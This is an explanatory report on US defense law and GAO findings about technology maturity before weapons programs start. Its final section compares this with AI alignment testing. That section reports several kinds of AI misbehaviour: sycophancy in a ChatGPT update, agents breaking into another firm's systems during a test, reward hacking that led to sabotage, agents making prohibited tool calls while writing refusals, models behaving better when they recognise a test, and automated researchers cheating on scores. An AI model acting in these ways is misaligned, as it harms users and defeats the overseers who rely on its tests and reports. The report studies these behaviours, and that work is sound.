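Congress made the maturity rule binding in the fiscal 2006 act, which became law in January 2006. Wifcon's *Requirement for Certification Before Major Defense Acquisition Program May Proceed* reprints the provision and the lawmakers' reasons for it. The House had wanted the secretary of defense to certify each program personally, at least 30 days before it was approved at Milestone B. Its armed services committee didn't think this would be a burden, since only 63 major programs had passed that milestone in ten years.

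The final law gave the job to the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a program may proceed. Depending on the program, this could be the acquisition chief of a military service or an undersecretary of defense. The official could not delegate the certification. The first of its seven parts was that the program's technology had been "demonstrated in a relevant environment". Others concerned whether the department could afford the weapon and whether it had studied the alternatives. This time the law included space programs.

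The 2006 law did not specify whose technical judgment the official should rely on. Congress did so in the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of May 2009. According to the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs*, the act required the official to base the finding on an independent review by the director of defense research and engineering, who did not run the program.

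The 2009 act also required a preliminary design review before Milestone B. After assessing the results, the official had to certify that the program was highly likely to accomplish its mission. The same wording appears in the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* (2016). GAO's statistical tests in 2020 linked such early reviews to lower growth in unit cost, so this part of the reform may have better evidence behind it than the more famous part.

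In the fiscal 2017 act, Congress replaced the research office's review with an independent technical risk assessment. The U.S. Code's *Independent technical risk assessments* requires the secretary of defense to conduct or approve one before Milestone B and again before production. Each assessment must identify any critical technology or manufacturing process that nobody has successfully demonstrated in a relevant environment. The requirement is broader than the 2009 review because it covers manufacturing and continues into production. But the law no longer names the reviewer, and it leaves the department to write the guidance for these assessments.

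At first, Congress received the certification itself, attached to the program's next regular report on cost and schedule, and its defense committees could ask for the reasoning behind it. After the fiscal 2017 act, the committees received a brief summary report on the milestone instead. From 2008, program managers had to tell the official immediately about any change that undermined the certification, and the official could withdraw it or rescind the program's approval.

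An official who could not certify the technology could ask for more work or waive the requirement. The law allowed a waiver only if the department could not otherwise meet critical national security objectives. The official had to send Congress written reasons for the waiver within 30 days.

The 2009 act made waivers less attractive. If a program received one, every budget request and performance report for it had to state prominently that the program had not met the certification requirements, until it did. A program manager competing for money would presumably have wanted to avoid that notice. In its *Technology Readiness Assessment (TRA) Deskbook* (2009), the Department of Defense said it would grant waivers only in extraordinary circumstances.

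### Why the law uses TRL 6

The statute does not mention TRLs. In its 2009 deskbook, the department equated a demonstration in a relevant environment with TRL 6, the stricter of two possible readings. The formal definition of TRL 5 also refers to a relevant environment, but at that level engineers need only test components or a rough assembly, while TRL 6 requires a model or prototype of the system or a major part of it.

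Congress took the phrase from the department's policy but left out the preference for an operational environment. The House committee quoted GAO on the need for mature technology but didn't explain why the bill set a lower standard than GAO's. One practical reason may be that an official can certify that a test took place, but a preference sets no requirement to certify.

The Department of Defense expected technologies to reach TRL 6 by Milestone B and TRL 7 by Milestone C, when production begins, so engineers would make the step between them during full development. The best argument for accepting TRL 6 at Milestone B is that a TRL 7 test needs a prototype at or near the planned system, and designing that system is largely what full development is for. A program that had to build the prototype first would need to do some of the development before it had approval to start.

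The problem is worse for software. Under the 2009 deskbook, software reaches TRL 7 only when programmers have written and tested all the code and integrated it into the whole system. A strict TRL 7 rule at Milestone B would require them to finish the software before its development officially began.

GAO replies that the department commits to a program's budget and delivery date at Milestone B. GAO argued in 2003 that invention can't be scheduled and its cost is hard to estimate, so unfinished technology is a weak basis for a program's estimates. If a radar first flies two years into full development, the department has already set both without knowing whether the radar works in flight. GAO's comparisons in 2006 and 2007 supported the higher standard, though only a handful of programs met the lower standard but not the higher one.

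GAO and the department both expect the weapon's technology to reach TRL 7, but they disagree about whether this should happen before or after the department commits to full development. The department accepted GAO's general warning and worded it more strongly than GAO sometimes did. Its deskbook states that programs with immature technologies "will incur cost growth and schedule slippage".

GAO's standard seems right for a component that engineers can test on another vehicle, as the Navy did with the Virginia-class periscope. It is much harder to justify for software or equipment that can't work apart from the finished weapon. GAO already makes an exception for satellites, and a few more exceptions would probably answer the department's strongest objection. They would also make it easier for program offices to argue that their own technology deserves an exception.

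### How a readiness assessment works

GAO and the department disagree about the threshold but largely agree on how to measure readiness. GAO's 2020 guide divides an assessment into five steps, which the department adopted in its 2023 guidebook. The department issued newer guidance in February 2025. According to AFACPO, an online index of acquisition documents, it also covers methods, roles, the choice of critical technologies and plans for maturing them.

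The first step is to plan the assessment and choose a team. In 2009 the process typically took a year or more for the largest programs. A senior science official in the military service nominated the reviewers, who were supposed to be experts with current experience and independent enough of the developers. They came from the service, other government agencies and outside organizations such as universities.

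Next, the team decides which technologies are critical. In 2009 the program manager proposed a list, the reviewers revised it, and a Pentagon research office had to agree to the final version.

The department's definition of a critical technology was close to GAO's, but in 2009 the department expanded it to include anything the weapon depends on that poses a major technological risk during detailed design or demonstration, even if it isn't new. People had been arguing over whether some risky items were "technology" or just "engineering", and the department wanted the assessment to cover both. The definition matters because an item that isn't on the list of critical technologies gets no rating. For example, the flight software that delayed the missile-warning satellites seems to have been missing from GAO's list for them.

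In the third step, the program manager gives the team test results and other evidence, including data from contractors. The team compares this evidence with the definitions of the technology readiness levels (TRLs). When several companies compete for a contract, the team has to assess the technology in each proposal, because a general finding that infrared sensors are mature would not show that the winning company's sensor works.

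The team then writes a report, which the department's research and engineering office reviews. Under an early edition of the Defense Acquisition University's *Defense Acquisition Guidebook*, the deputy undersecretary for science and technology was supposed to direct a new, independent assessment if the science office rejected a service's findings.

Finally, managers use the report to decide whether a technology can move forward, needs more work or should be dropped. If they keep an immature technology, they write a maturation plan that lists the remaining steps and the effort required. For a sensor that has reached TRL 5 in laboratory tests, the plan might call for a more representative prototype and tests under realistic heat and vibration, with a cost and date for each. If the last test is scheduled for six months after Milestone B, officials can see that they need to postpone the milestone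 or find another sensor.

The reviewers are only partly independent of the program. Under the 2009 procedure, the program manager paid for the assessment, suggested what expertise the team needed and supplied the evidence. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its 2023 guidebook that an organization's culture and biases can affect the results. The guidebook's recommendations are optional. A program with an independent technical risk assessment doesn't need to write a separate readiness report, though it must still assess and document the maturity of its critical technologies.

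### How the middle tier route avoids these rules

Congress created the middle tier of acquisition (MTA) route in the fiscal 2016 defense authorization act. The rules on technology maturity apply to major defense acquisition programs, mostly at Milestone B. MTA programs are outside that category and start without a Milestone B decision, so an official can start an expensive one with immature technology and never need a waiver.

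The department published its instruction for the route in December 2019 and amended it in November 2024, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. In July 2026 GAO found that the policy still did not clearly require programs to start with mature technologies or to develop immature ones separately. The department agreed with GAO's recommendation to change this.

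There is a reasonable argument for a lower standard here. Half of the route's purpose is to build prototypes, and technologies mature through prototype testing. If a rule required TRL 7 at the start, some of these programs would need to begin with the maturity they are meant to achieve.

But a program with several immature technologies is a bad fit for this route, because any one of them can use up the five years allowed. A more sensible rule might allow a prototype program one or two unproven technologies and require the rest to be mature. The program would then have a realistic chance of finishing, and the department would still learn whether the new technology works.

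If an MTA program later moves to the standard route and goes through Milestone B as a major program, the rules apply then. By that point the department may have spent five years and billions of dollars on the program, and officials are likely to find it harder to reject an immature technology than at the beginning.

### What changed in December 2024

The fiscal 2025 act, signed on December 23, 2024, replaced the certification with a list of 15 factors, now in Title 10 of the U.S. Code. Before approving Milestone B, the official must confirm having considered them, including whether the technology has been demonstrated in a relevant environment. The official must also ensure that enough is known about the program to justify full development.

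The most natural reading of the act is that a demonstration at TRL 6 is no longer a strict legal condition for starting a major program, though department policy can still require one. The act also deleted the waiver, which an official would need to approve a program that fails a requirement, but not to decide that other factors matter more. The wording leaves some room for argument, because the list states the demonstration as a fact and not as a question.

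Other safeguards ended at the same time. The law no longer forbids the official to delegate the decision, and budget documents no longer have to include the notice about unmet requirements. The official must send Congress a written record of the decision within 15 days, stating that the official considered the factors, but Congress receives the reasons only if one of its committees asks.

The changes are easiest to see for a single case. Suppose a program wants to begin full development of a new radar that has reached only TRL 5:

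| Period or route | What approval would require | What Congress would receive |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 to 2005 | An exception to department policy, which called for a mature alternative | An annual report naming the program and justifying the choice |
| 2006 to early 2009 | A waiver on national security grounds | The waiver and the reasons for it, within 30 days |
| Mid-2009 to December 2024 | The same waiver | The same, plus a notice in the program's budget documents |
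| Since December 2024 | A written record that the official considered the factors | The record within 15 days, with an explanation on request |
| Middle tier | No Milestone B decision | Nothing under the Milestone B law |

An independent technical risk assessment is still mandatory before Milestone B, so the official approving the radar should at least know that it is immature. The earlier version of the law (FindLaw, 2024) required one before Milestone A as well, to identify the technologies that needed to mature. In the fiscal 2025 act, Congress also dropped this early assessment, which would have given programs the most time to act on its findings.

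One argument for the new approach is that the old certification treated every major program alike, so officials may have spent a lot of effort documenting compliance for programs with little technical risk. A required demonstration can also delay a weapon the military urgently needs, though the old law already allowed a waiver for urgent needs and required the official to explain the decision to Congress. The new law gives officials the same freedom in ordinary cases and requires less explanation.

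### The 2026 act and the new acquisition strategy

The fiscal 2026 act, Public Law 119-60 of December 18, 2025, kept the technology factor and did not restore the certification. According to the U.S. Code, the act changed the Milestone B section only by deleting a factor about the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a group of senior officers who review what weapons need to do. That left 14 factors. The law on independent technical risk assessments has not changed since December 2024.

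The deletion matched a larger change within the department. In an April 2025 executive order, the president told the secretary of defense to speed up acquisition and remove unnecessary internal rules. The secretary responded on November 7 with memoranda on the acquisition system and the requirements process. The department stopped using its old process for setting requirements, and a replacement took effect in January 2026.

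The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, also from November 2025, is meant to give program leaders more freedom to move money without congressional approval. It includes the middle tier in its plans for reducing regulation. GovWin's *What to Know about the New Defense Acquisition Transformation Strategy* reports that the department will rely more on the middle tier's approval processes.

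The duty to consider technology at Milestone B remains, because a strategy can't amend a statute, but the strategy can affect how many programs face that duty. If the department starts more expensive weapons on the middle tier, the choice of route could matter more than any further change to the Milestone B law. The department's promise to GAO to write a maturity rule for the middle tier is therefore more important than it would have been when most large programs took the standard route.

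## Have programs done better under the rules?

GAO's recent assessments give little sign that programs are doing better. Major programs that have not yet fielded a weapon expect to take longer than those that have, and almost half of the middle tier programs that GAO counted began with immature technology. But these figures are a weak test of the rules, because they combine major programs that started many years apart, and the Milestone B rules never covered the middle tier.

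### Why the portfolio totals don't answer the question

In the assessments from 2005 to 2008, only 10 to 16 percent of programs had met GAO's standard of starting development with all their critical technologies mature. The 2006 law should have raised the share that reached TRL 6, but it gave programs no legal reason to reach TRL 7.

GAO has since changed what it scores, which makes it hard to extend the older figures. The scorecards in GAO's 2026 assessment rate major programs on practices such as collecting feedback from users and building digital models of the weapon, but not on whether the technology was mature when development started.

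The cost totals have a different problem. In its 2020 assessment, GAO put growth since first estimates at 54 percent for total cost and 30 percent for schedules. These totals cover old and new programs together, so they can't show which group did better. Suppose older programs account for $80 billion of a portfolio's original estimates and newer ones for $20 billion:

| | Growth in older programs | Growth in newer programs | Growth in the whole portfolio |
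|---|---|---|---|
| Newer programs do much better | 65% | 10% | 54% |
| Newer programs do much worse | 45% | 90% | 54% |

Even separate figures for each group could mislead, because newer programs have had less time to overrun, and most development cost growth tends to come after the critical design review.

A fair comparison would look at programs at the same age. For example, researchers could measure cost growth five years after Milestone B for programs approved from 2001 to 2005 and from 2010 to 2014, including any the department later canceled. Copeland and colleagues compared programs by start date, but their data ended too early to judge the 2006 and 2009 laws.

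The yearly changes in cost estimates depend heavily on a few programs. In June 2025, GAO reported that the combined estimates for 30 major programs had risen by $49.3 billion in a year, with the Sentinel nuclear missile program accounting for 73 percent of the increase. A year later, 46 of the 72 major programs with cost data reported increases and 16 reported decreases. Among the programs GAO examined in detail, one of the two largest increases came from a plan to buy more aircraft carriers, which is weak evidence about whether the technology was ready.

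### Time to a first capability

In July 2026, GAO found that 43 major programs had reached initial operational capability, after an average of 132 months. Another 17 expected to take 149 months. The remaining 15 had no date or a classified one.

The 17-month difference between the two averages is a substantial delay for a military unit waiting for equipment, though GAO called it "minimal variation". The expected time also rose by 18 months in GAO's 2025 assessment, to almost 12 years, and is now just over 12.

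The gap could exist even if newer programs are no slower, because slow programs stay unfinished for longer and so make up a larger share of the unfinished group. Suppose that for decades the department has started two programs every year, one that takes 6 years and one that takes 18. The average program takes 12 years. At any given time, about 6 fast programs and 18 slow ones are unfinished, and those take 15 years on average.

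However, the 149 months is a forecast, and it is probably too low. In 2025, six programs had postponed their initial capability by more than a year. Only two did so in 2026, but GAO found eight more that had postponed earlier steps, such as operational testing or a production decision, without delaying initial capability by a similar amount. The Columbia-class submarine's initial capability is officially 6 months late, although the program expects the first boat at least 18 months after its contracted delivery date.

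Canceling a slow program can also make the portfolio look faster. A program that struggles for 13 years and is then canceled has no time to initial capability, so it is left out of the average.

### Results in the middle tier

Middle tier programs have only five years, so immature technology should show its effects quickly. According to GAO, 18 of 40 programs between 2018 and 2025 entered this route with immature technology, some of it only at TRL 3 or 4. Eight of these programs appear to still be on the route, and seven of the eight still have immature technology.

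Comparing the other 22 programs, or 55 percent, with the 12 percent of mature starts in 2008 may overstate the improvement, because the two counts differ. In 2008, a single unproven technology was enough to put a program in the immature group, while the newer count seems to include only programs with several.

Eleven middle tier programs started without identifying any critical technologies, so nobody could rate them. One was the XM30, an armored infantry vehicle. The Army made it a middle tier program in 2018 and identified its critical technologies only seven years later, when several turned out to be immature. If all 11 are among the 40, then 18 of the 29 programs with ratings, or 62 percent, started with immature technology.

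The outcomes are also poor. In 2025, GAO looked at seven former middle tier programs that had started with low levels of maturity, and none was ready for production or fielding when its effort ended, though some of these efforts were meant only to build prototypes. In 2026, GAO reported that nine programs with several immature technologies had made only limited progress in maturing them. This is more worrying, because even an effort meant only to build prototypes should make more progress than that.

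GAO gives no comparable success rate for programs that started with mature technology. It says some of them did better, but it describes only one in any detail. Of the four programs that entered the middle tier to field a weapon rapidly, without a prototyping phase first, only one has fully moved into production. Programs that start with immature technology clearly tend to miss the five-year target, but other middle-tier programs may often miss it too.

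### The F-15EX and the B-52

GAO cites the F-15EX fighter as a success. Its critical technologies were at TRL 7 or higher when it entered the middle tier, and it moved into full-rate production within five years. The program to replace the B-52 bomber's engines also began in the middle tier, but it now expects to provide an initial capability 14 years after it started.

The comparison is imperfect because full-rate production and initial capability are different milestones, and the 14 years is a forecast. More importantly, the F-15EX is a new version of a fighter that had been in production for decades, so it had a mostly proven design and a working production line as well as mature technology. GAO's example doesn't show how much each of these helped.

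The B-52's new engines are also fairly conventional. They are commercial engines adapted for military use, and the main technical problem was fitting them to a bomber designed in the 1950s. Design tests showed that air entered the engines unevenly, which affected how well they ran. Engineers had to redesign the inlet and did not resolve the problem until June 2025.

Other delays had little to do with technology. Program officials told GAO that the critical design review slipped by three years because choosing an engine took time, funding was limited, and the engine and wiring required detailed work. By October 2025 the program had demonstrated technical maturity, but the Air Force postponed full development again while it studied whether it could afford the upgrade.

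A separate program to replace the B-52's radar is a better test of how much mature technology helps. The Air Force chose an off-the-shelf radar that some fighters already used. Yet by May 2025 the cost per aircraft had risen more than 15 percent over the baseline, enough to require a formal notice to Congress. Production is due to start 31 months late. Officials blamed long waits for radars, late laboratory equipment, and underestimating the complexity of the installation kits.

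The Air Force left out five of the 25 planned radar capabilities to control costs. A radar that works on a fighter can still be hard to install in a 1950s bomber.

### Three programs that ended or shrank

In 2025 and 2026, the department entirely or mostly abandoned three large programs. GAO attributes all three decisions to long delays and development problems that the programs could not overcome. It doesn't trace any of them to a critical technology that was immature at the start.

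The Navy intended the Constellation-class frigate to be a low-risk ship. It based the design on an Italian frigate already in service and expected to make limited changes, but the Navy's performance and technical requirements led to many more. By July 2025 the shipbuilder reported that the design had gained more than 1,100 metric tons. To save weight, the Navy and the shipbuilder considered removing backup systems and reducing the ship's firefighting capacity.

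Construction began long before the design was finished. The Navy committed more than $3.4 billion to six ships before completing the basic and functional design, which sets out how the ship's systems work and fit together. More than three years into construction, the functional design was 87 percent complete. In November 2025 the secretary of the Navy cut the planned class from 20 ships to two, and those two were still under review in early 2026.

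The Navy described the cut as a strategic shift, while GAO called it a predictable result of a flawed acquisition strategy. Both could be true, but the ship's weight and unfinished design are strong evidence for GAO's view. The frigate's main problems were changing requirements and starting construction too soon. These are closer to failures at GAO's second knowledge point, which concerns the design, than at the first.

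The Navy is now trying again with a frigate derived from a Coast Guard cutter. Officials say the hull and the systems that run through the ship will not change, and they have given the frigate a less demanding mission. It should be a useful comparison with the Constellation, unless the Navy starts adding requirements again.

The Space Force wanted the Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX) to replace the ground system that controls GPS satellites. OCX failed mainly because of its software, which accounted for about 41 percent of the system's cost. In July 2025, after more than a decade of work, the Space Force accepted the main part of the system from the contractor, Raytheon, with several waivers.

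Testers then found serious problems when they connected it to the rest of the GPS network. The system had defects in how it managed the satellites and in its cybersecurity, and it could not yet meet a requirement for keeping accurate time. The Space Force ended the program in April 2026, after spending more than $7 billion, and decided to upgrade the existing ground system instead.

Program officials blamed technical difficulties, poor systems engineering and the contractor's performance. GAO had also warned in 2019 that the program wasn't acting on feedback from users, which left a growing list of unresolved problems. Immature technology may have contributed to some of the technical difficulties, but rating each component's readiness would probably not have revealed how the system would behave once the components were connected.

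The M-10 Booker, an Army armored vehicle, is a less useful case. The Army canceled it under a directive to stop buying obsolete systems and drop ineffective or redundant programs. This suggests the Army no longer thought the vehicle was worth buying, but it isn't evidence that the technology was immature.

Therefore, a rule about technology readiness would probably not have saved any of the three programs. Better control of requirements might have helped the frigate, and earlier testing of the connected system might have helped OCX.

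### What GAO now recommends

GAO has broadened its advice to deal with such problems. In 2023 it studied 14 leading companies and found that they develop complex products in repeated cycles of design, testing and production. Engineers and users can change the product during each cycle, before the company commits to the next. GAO contrasts this "iterative" approach with the department's usual "linear" one, in which officials set the requirements at the start and spend years trying to meet them.

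The first goal is a minimum viable product, the smallest set of capabilities that users would find valuable and that the developer can deliver quickly. If a technology isn't ready, the developer saves it for a later version. For example, an aircraft might enter service with an existing radar while engineers work on a better one. GAO also recommends modular parts with standard connections, so that replacing them is practical.

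This mostly extends the 1999 advice. GAO still wants technologies to reach a level such as TRL 7 before product development begins, and it now applies that standard to each version of the product. The Navy took a similar approach with the Virginia-class submarine's torpedo ejection system.

The larger change is to requirements and baselines. GAO's older model called for developers to match technology to a set of requirements and then measure the program against its first estimates. Under the newer approach, requirements change as developers learn what works, and managers repeatedly ask whether the product is still worth the money. This is sensible, but it makes cost growth harder to interpret, because a program can stay within its budget by delivering less. Someone then has to decide whether the developers cut requirements because of what they learned or simply failed to deliver what they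 had promised.

The B-52 radar shows how hard this can be. The Air Force described the reduced radar as a minimum viable product. GAO disagreed, because the Air Force had first fixed all the requirements and dropped some only after spending time and money on them. The users had agreed to the reduction, and the missing capabilities could come in a later upgrade, so the result may not differ much from a planned first version, although the department paid for work it then set aside.

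Some weapons are also hard to deliver in stages. Officials in the B-52 engine program said they couldn't use an iterative strategy because all the systems needed for flight have to work fully from the start. That objection is reasonable for the engines, but less so for the cockpit displays the program is also replacing.

Delivering in stages helps only if developers have time to learn from each stage. The Space Development Agency, part of the Space Force, buys missile-tracking satellites in batches. It expects to demonstrate the first batch in operation in January 2027. By then, the contracts for the third batch will be 13 months old, and the second batch will be less than six months from its first launch. If the demonstration reveals a basic fault, the agency may have to fix it in three batches instead of one.

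Few programs have adopted the approach so far. Of the 48 programs that GAO reviewed for these practices, 16 reported having or planning a minimum viable product that fully met GAO's criteria. In the middle tier, whose purpose is speed, 14 of 23 programs didn't intend to develop a minimum viable product.

There is less evidence that iterative development helps weapons programs than that mature technology does. GAO's 2026 assessment counts the programs that use iterative practices but doesn't test whether those programs have smaller overruns. Successful companies are useful models, but studying only them can't show how often the same methods fail. The department would also need enough skilled people to manage repeated cycles of testing and redesign, and 37 of the 48 programs reported staff reductions.

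### The 2026 recommendation

GAO made one new recommendation in July 2026, on technology readiness, and the department accepted it. Under the recommendation, programs that are meant to deliver quickly and that combine several technologies would start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. The wording seems to allow a prototype program built around a single new technology.

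GAO still listed the recommendation as open on July 23, but that was only three weeks after publication, too soon to tell much about how the department will respond.

The department had already begun some related changes. According to GAO, its November 2025 strategy calls for middle tier programs to use lists of critical technologies and plans for maturing them, for both guidance and oversight. But the strategy also suggests that readiness assessments for rapid prototypes could cover only integration, or how well the parts work together. Such assessments would catch problems like the B-52's engine inlet but could miss a component that doesn't work reliably by itself.

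It is less clear who would pay to mature the technology separately. GAO acknowledges that programs have largely used the middle tier for this work and have no other way to get technologies ready for quick use in a weapon. In January 2026 the department told its chief technology officer to bring its research and innovation organizations closer to the weapons programs, which might help. Without money for laboratory work, a stricter rule for the middle tier could leave promising technologies stuck at TRL 5, or encourage program offices to rate them more generously.

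## What has happened when AI alignment methods were relied on before realistic tests?

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT a few days after release because the new version flattered users and urged impulsive actions. In July 2026 the company's AI agents broke into another firm's computers during a test. Both problems became known only after OpenAI had committed to the models involved, but only the ChatGPT case was mainly a failure of an alignment method. More systematic evidence comes from several experiments, which suggest that good behavior in simple tests often doesn't carry over to real work, although some tests make a model look worse than it is.

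### Matching the terms

The comparison with weapons needs an equivalent for each of GAO's terms:

| Weapons acquisition | AI alignment |
|---|---|
| Critical technology | The alignment method that a training run or release relies on |
| Program start | The decision to train or deploy a model in reliance on that method |
| Relevant environment (TRL 6) | Simulated tasks, with imitation tools or replayed conversations |
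| Operational environment (TRL 7) | Long tasks with real tools and real access, and no sign of a test |
| Cost and schedule growth | Repairs, paused training and late releases, plus any harm to outsiders |

Many current models work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A realistic test therefore needs long tasks and real access to files, accounts or networks. It also has to look like ordinary work, because an AI model, unlike a radar, may recognize a test and change its behavior.

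An alignment method is also harder to test on its own than a radar. Training changes the whole model, so developers can test a training method only on a model that has gone through it, and the result may not hold for the next model. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. An alignment method may therefore need to be proven again for each major model, like an old component moved to a harsher setting.

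The incidents of 2026 involved failures of both alignment and containment, but only the alignment failures are directly relevant to the comparison with immature technology. Developers often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the agents can affect. If an agent tries to break out, its alignment training has failed, and if it succeeds, the containment has failed too.

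### From conversation to tool use

Much safety training uses conversations to teach a model to refuse harmful requests and answer honestly. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported an experiment on whether this kind of training also works for agents. Its researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training environments, and the model began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. After standard safety training with chat-style prompts, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. Anyone who had tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the training had worked.

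An AI agent's actions can also contradict what it writes within a single task. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares a text-only chatbot with an agent that can use tools. In some cases the agent wrote a refusal but made the prohibited tool call anyway, so a test that scored only the text would have counted some of these cases as safe. The paper recommends measuring unsafe advice separately from unsafe actions, and attempts that safeguards block separately from those that succeed.

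Training on agentic tasks may not solve the problem either if it covers too few of them. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), researchers trained models to imitate either a teacher that carried out tasks safely or one that ignored safety. The models learned to imitate both about equally easily on the training tasks, but had considerably more trouble imitating the safe teacher on new tasks. The researchers think this is partly because what counts as safe depends on the task in complicated ways. For example, deleting a file may be the purpose of one task and a serious mistake in another.

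Another experiment was more encouraging. Developers often keep training a model after its safety training, which could undo the gains. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this with four models and 144 multi-step tasks. The researchers expected later training for helpfulness to weaken safety dramatically, but 84 percent of the safety gains survived. The tools were simulated, so the test is closer to TRL 6 than TRL 7. Still, it is some evidence that safety training for agents is less fragile than many people had assumed.

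### When a model recognizes the test

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported on training models to consult a written set of principles before acting. The training was meant to prevent covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from a user. Across a range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for the smaller o4-mini. However, the trained models also recognized more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition itself reduced covert actions.

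A simple formula shows why this matters. If *a* is the share of trials in which the model recognizes the test, then:

measured rate = *a* × (rate when it recognizes the test) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model recognizes 90 percent of its tests (an invented figure) and never misbehaves in those. A measured misbehavior rate of 0.4 percent would then mean a rate of 4 percent in the remaining tests. If the model rarely suspected a test in real use, it would misbehave there almost ten times as often as the test result suggested. The training could still have helped a good deal, but the size of the improvement would be much less certain than it looks.

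Tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test checked whether agents respected warnings they came across during long tasks. The real cases came from anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

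In their written reasoning, the models mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of the test cases. They succeeded in 61.3 percent of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8 percent when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their data. That makes sense, because a model that mistakes a warning for a planted trick has a reason to ignore it.

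Hsu and Arnesen also tested the explanation with an experiment. Telling agents that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what it was testing changed their results substantially. Their results improved when the stated purpose was correct and got worse when it was wrong.

The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore useful for ranking models, but it poorly predicted how often each would ignore a warning. A developer that treated the score as a forecast might have held back a model for a fault that would occur less often in practice than in the test.

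Even real use doesn't fully meet the standard of showing no sign of a test, because mentions of being tested also appeared in the models' output in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real cases. Whether an environment counts as operational is therefore much more a matter of degree for AI than for a radar aboard an aircraft.

### Automated alignment research

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) checked whether new alignment methods work outside the tests used to develop them. AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods for ten known problems, including deception, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Most of the models they tried to fix were much smaller than Opus 4.8.

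For each problem, the agents tried to raise a model's scores on three to five benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. They could train the model for about 30 minutes per attempt. Chen and colleagues measured progress on each benchmark as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 40 to 70 percent would have closed half the gap to 100 percent. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark. If a model failed to improve on any single benchmark, its overall score was zero, so an agent couldn't do well by concentrating on the easiest one. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

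They then tested the best methods under new conditions:

- On a benchmark hidden from the agents, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten problems.
- The gains also appeared in models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.
- In simulated conversations of up to five turns, in which an auditing program called Petri tried to provoke bad behavior, the new methods did better on almost every problem.

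These are better checks than most weapons managers had when they committed to a technology at TRL 3. But all the tests were artificial, and five turns is short compared with a day of agent work. The methods probably reached TRL 5 or 6 by GAO's definitions. Chen and colleagues call their tests proxies for misbehavior in deployment, and they did not check whether the gains persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

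They also tried the approach on a much larger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5, which is somewhat less capable, created training data to correct it. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, which needed only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65 percent on a Petri audit of all ten problems, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

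That gets most of the score with few resources, but Petri was both the target and the measure in this experiment. The 65 percent is the best of many attempts to do well on a known audit, so the model could do worse in unfamiliar situations. The audit results from the earlier experiments with smaller models are more convincing because the agents had worked on different benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of those attempts became a reported method. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could also produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, leading a developer to rely on a faulty method with full confidence. Fixed benchmarks reduce this danger because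 they leave less to human judgment, but they don't help with problems that nobody has learned to measure.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, is the clearest case of a developer relying on an alignment method that later failed in use. The company had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the failed update went wrong.

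OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

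Before the release, OpenAI's tests of the model's behavior generally looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they did not specifically report sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company chose to rely on its positive measurements over the testers' impressions.

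OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a rollback to the old version that took about 24 hours.

The delay was therefore short, but ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI acknowledged that such behavior raised concerns about mental health, emotional dependence and risky actions. It did not estimate how many people the update had harmed or what the reversal had cost.

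More realism would not have been enough to prevent this. Real users tried the model in the trial, which is roughly what TRL 7 requires, but the trial measured whether they liked the answers, and flattering answers are easy to like. A small trial that tested specifically for sycophancy might have found the problem, and OpenAI promised afterward to add such tests to its release process.

The case also resembles the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, whose components were mostly mature but failed when engineers put them together. OpenAI tested its changes individually and then tested the finished model, but its tests of the finished model didn't cover the problem the combination had created.

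### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

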